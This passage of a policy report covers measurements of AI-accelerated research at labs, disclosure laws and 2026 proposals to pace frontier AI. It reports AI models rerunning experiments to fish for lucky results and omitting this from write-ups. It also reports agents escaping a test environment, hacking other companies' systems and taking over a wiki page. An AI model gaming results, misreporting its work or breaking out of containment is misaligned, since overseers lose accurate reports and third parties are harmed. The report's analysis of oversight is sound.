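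Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the improvement from SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from repeated runs, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, the models mostly left this out and exaggerated how new their methods were. A company that used such results would have to check each one, which would take up some of the time automation saved.

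The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so Owen and Bye treat the models' attempts as a test of execution rather than invention. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing SDPO, but did not match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test covered only one task, which was demanding because Epoch AI compared the models with a human success it already knew about. Most human researchers given the same chips and the same assignment might not have invented anything as good as SDPO. The result is strong evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers, but weak evidence about how much it was speeding them up, because models that cannot invent a good method can still help people test their own ideas faster.

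### An outside estimate of the pace

METR has come closest to publishing a figure for the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

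According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had contributed in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

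Davidson's thresholds measure software progress alone, whereas this figure also includes improvement from using more computing power. Suppose that computing power and software each supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that the contribution from computing power has not changed. Software progress would then have to be 2.8 times as fast for the total pace to rise to 1.9 times its old level. That is close to Davidson's danger level of 3X, while the unconverted figure is just below his warning level of 2X. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 into 1.2 to 4.8. Davidson also uses a different baseline, 2020–23. An outside team with good access can therefore detect that a company has probably accelerated, but it cannot yet determine which of his thresholds the company has passed.

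Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a more precise private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

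No company appears to have published its pace of software progress. OpenAI's November report includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of output, but a capability index does not separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power. To separate the two, a company would also have to disclose how much computing power it used for each model. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much they used for the main training run.

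The index also needs tests that the newest models cannot already pass. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. If the tests become too easy, a company's measured progress could level off while its actual progress is still accelerating.

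## Disclosure rules and preparations to slow down, 2025 and 2026

Measuring the speed of research is useful only if someone outside the company learns the result and the company has decided in advance how to respond. In April 2025, a month after Eth and Davidson's report, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed safeguards for both disclosure and response. The paper followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors come from institutions in China and North America. It cites Eth and Davidson for the risk that automated research could make dangerous capabilities grow faster, not for their policy recommendations.

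### Thresholds on paper

A company crosses the first of Clymer and colleagues' two thresholds when AI agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up its AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, the company should thoroughly understand how its systems are being built and tested, even where agents do the work, and be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power without permission.

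This is a low bar compared with the speed-ups in Davidson's note. If research depended only on labour, laying off half the staff would halve output, so AI would have to double output to matter as much. But research also needs chips, so the loss would be smaller, about 30% by the formula Davidson used for compute bottlenecks. To match that, AI would only have to make software progress 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic had probably crossed this threshold by March 2026, when the median answer in its staff survey was a fourfold gain in output. Even if the staff overestimated as badly as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold.

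The second threshold is much higher. It is met when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By that point, Clymer and colleagues want companies to have security that can stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. They also want companies to rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from systems used internally.

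Eth and Davidson had not said who their "trusted 3rd parties" were, whereas "home governments" is specific. But governments would learn about dangers, not about the speed of research. Clymer and colleagues do suggest that companies measure the pace of algorithmic progress as one of several possible indicators. They propose no specific metric for the second threshold, because a company whose progress is accelerating cannot be confident that the trend will last. They also describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company that crossed one unprepared would not break any commitment.

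Companies' frontier safety frameworks come closer to setting a trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025 has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which it defines as two years' worth of average 2018–2024 gains in one year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also reach this level. OpenAI committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

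These figures resemble Davidson's 2X warning sign and the 5X threshold in his report with Eth, but they describe AI progress as a whole, including gains from more computing power. Suppose again that software supplied half of past progress and that the contribution from computing power stays the same. Software progress would have to be three times as fast for total progress to double, and nine times as fast for total progress to be five times as fast. The first of these, three times, is Davidson's danger level. OpenAI's speed criterion would then permit far more software acceleration than Eth and Davidson's example, though its alternative criterion might apply sooner.

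*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish most often, which cover productivity, experiments and the use of AI agents, and found that neither company had proposed a level at which these metrics would trigger limits. It is hard to say what share of code or number of agent hours should do so. The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom thought that the more concrete a red line was, the less it had to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

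Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people still understand the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and the staff responsible must explain it without AI help. If they can't, any development that depends on that work stops until they can. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release models. By contrast, when Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a piece of work, a person has supervised and approved the output but need not have understood it.

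Such an audit would slow a company down when AI was producing work faster than its staff could follow. Davidson's warning signs would still be needed, because a company whose staff kept up could pass every audit while its research accelerated sharply.

### Reporting duties in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a US technology policy think tank, found that these frameworks must cover models used internally, but that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into other companies' systems.

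SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose research had tripled in speed would have to mention this only if it bore on such an assessment. The law also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger, which is close to the whistleblower protection Eth and Davidson wanted.

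The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer to covering research automation. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for serious risks. Signatories report to the European Commission's AI Office, mainly in a document they submit before putting a model on the market. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for some time before the report is due, and the code includes no measure of research speed for companies to report.

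Bills before the US Congress in August 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Of these texts, it comes closest to making a speed-up reportable, though the duty depends on a model's capabilities rather than the pace of the company's research.

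### What companies should publish

The Institute for Progress wants companies to disclose much more than these laws and bills would require. Its list includes the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, the gap between internal and released models, the division of computing power among activities, and incidents arising from automated research. Companies would also publish how quickly their models were improving and break down the improvement by source, including training, algorithms and data. METR's published estimate for Anthropic lacks such a breakdown.

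The Institute proposes five criteria for acting while the size of the risk is unknown. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have few downsides, or bring other benefits, even if the risk proves small. It should not systematically put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that others could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Publishing metrics easily meets these criteria, since the information would help policymakers and researchers even if no intelligence explosion occurred.

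Companies have a commercial reason to refuse disclosure, and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for the same reason. The Institute for Progress considers such concerns manageable. It argues that leading US and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry-wide technical metrics, and that the public interest in company-specific figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

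METR and Anthropic reached a partial compromise. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Rivals could therefore read the conclusion without learning the methods behind it. But they also learned how fast Anthropic was moving, which could make them hurry unless they learned just as much about its safeguards.

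Voluntary disclosure also lets a company choose what to reveal. The Institute for Progress warns that evaluating the risk takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. OpenAI itself reported the July break-out, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) says evidence later emerged of an incident the company had not disclosed, in which a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. The Institute proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, inside the leading companies. But it does not recommend legally requiring companies to publish their research metrics, so they could still leave out the unflattering ones.

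### Calls to slow down, June to September 2026

In the June 2026 report that gave its figures on research automation, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would do little except change who was in the lead.

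Davidson's exception for less cautious rivals applied only to his speed limit, whereas Anthropic made the pause itself depend on its rivals, however cautious they were. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause would be hard to verify, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. The inspection systems behind nuclear treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic did not expect to have that long.

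The proposal met with suspicion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race where it was a front-runner, and that no treaty obliged its competitors to follow. Critics had already accused the company of fear-based marketing over its Mythos model. Anthropic would give up nothing until its rivals accepted the same terms, so the offer is weak evidence against that charge.

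A week after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, they wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for US rules that would require tests for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

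In July, OpenAI paused some of its own training after the break-out from its test environment, and Altman said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

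The signatories of the open letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warn that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter specifies no speed or date and commits their employers to nothing. OpenAI endorsed the letter, adding that the world might need to limit the pace "at some point in the future".

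The Institute for Progress considered "pacing" too vague a term to judge and argued that slowing AI down could delay new medicines and economic growth. Its own version would start with thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. Fist and Khan, two of the Institute's researchers, argue that this could spread the benefits of AI more widely than concentrating on internal research would. They add that without a plan, governments might respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. Under their proposal, a slowdown would delay fewer benefits, but those that require a more capable model would still arrive later.

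The Institute also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to prepare risk thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which crossing a threshold would lead to a safeguard or a decision about release. These guidelines resemble Davidson's warning signs, except that they would not be binding. The Institute thinks they would be useful mainly for getting government and industry to plan ahead.

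By September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws thought such laws would not be enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to pace development together, saying this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Two days later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety standards. He argued that frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's should become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

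Pachocki also sees a strong argument for continuing, since he thinks defending against dangerous AI will require powerful AI. Kahn calls this circular because it means responding to the danger of powerful AI by building more of it. Pachocki partly anticipates the criticism by saying the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he wants companies to combine a slowdown with automated safety research. He does not say how fast is too fast. OpenAI was still aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

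Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's break-out had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

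Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

### The November plan

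METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in early November. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

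The speed limit is a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. Bodkin and colleagues had already cited a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before companies use a model in AI research.

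A waiting period has a practical advantage over Davidson's thresholds, because nobody has to measure software progress to enforce it. Evaluators inside a company need to know when a model finished training and what the staff are using it for. The wait also matters more as progress speeds up. As an illustration, suppose that it adds its full length to the time between one generation of models and the next:

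| Time between generations with no wait | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% of the original | 62% |
| 60 days | 81% | 44% |
| 30 days | 68% | 29% |

The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which just reaches the "year or two" that Amodei wanted in September. Amodei calls the 14-day wait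 an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. Amodei replies in his essay that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

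Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This actual delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than the conditional offer in June. But Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it, and Anthropic itself will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to continue. Under Davidson's proposal, a warning sign agreed in advance would have triggered the pause, and an outside body would have had to approve high-stakes decisions afterwards.

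Foreign competition remains the hardest objection to binding limits. The Institute for Progress accepts that rules enforced only within the United States could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. It proposes technology for verifying how other countries use their AI chips, talks with China on shared guidelines, and tighter export controls to extend the American lead. A commenter on Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the lead seemed to require the acceleration that pacing was supposed to restrain. Most of the Institute's measures would avoid this by holding competitors back or protecting American technology from theft, but they might make China less willing to cooperate. Amodei supports both export controls and talks, and he welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

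Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, meaning that regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always advocated regulation, even when this brought such accusations.

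The charge fits some parts of the November plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators would burden smaller developers most, because they have fewer staff to deal with them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up.
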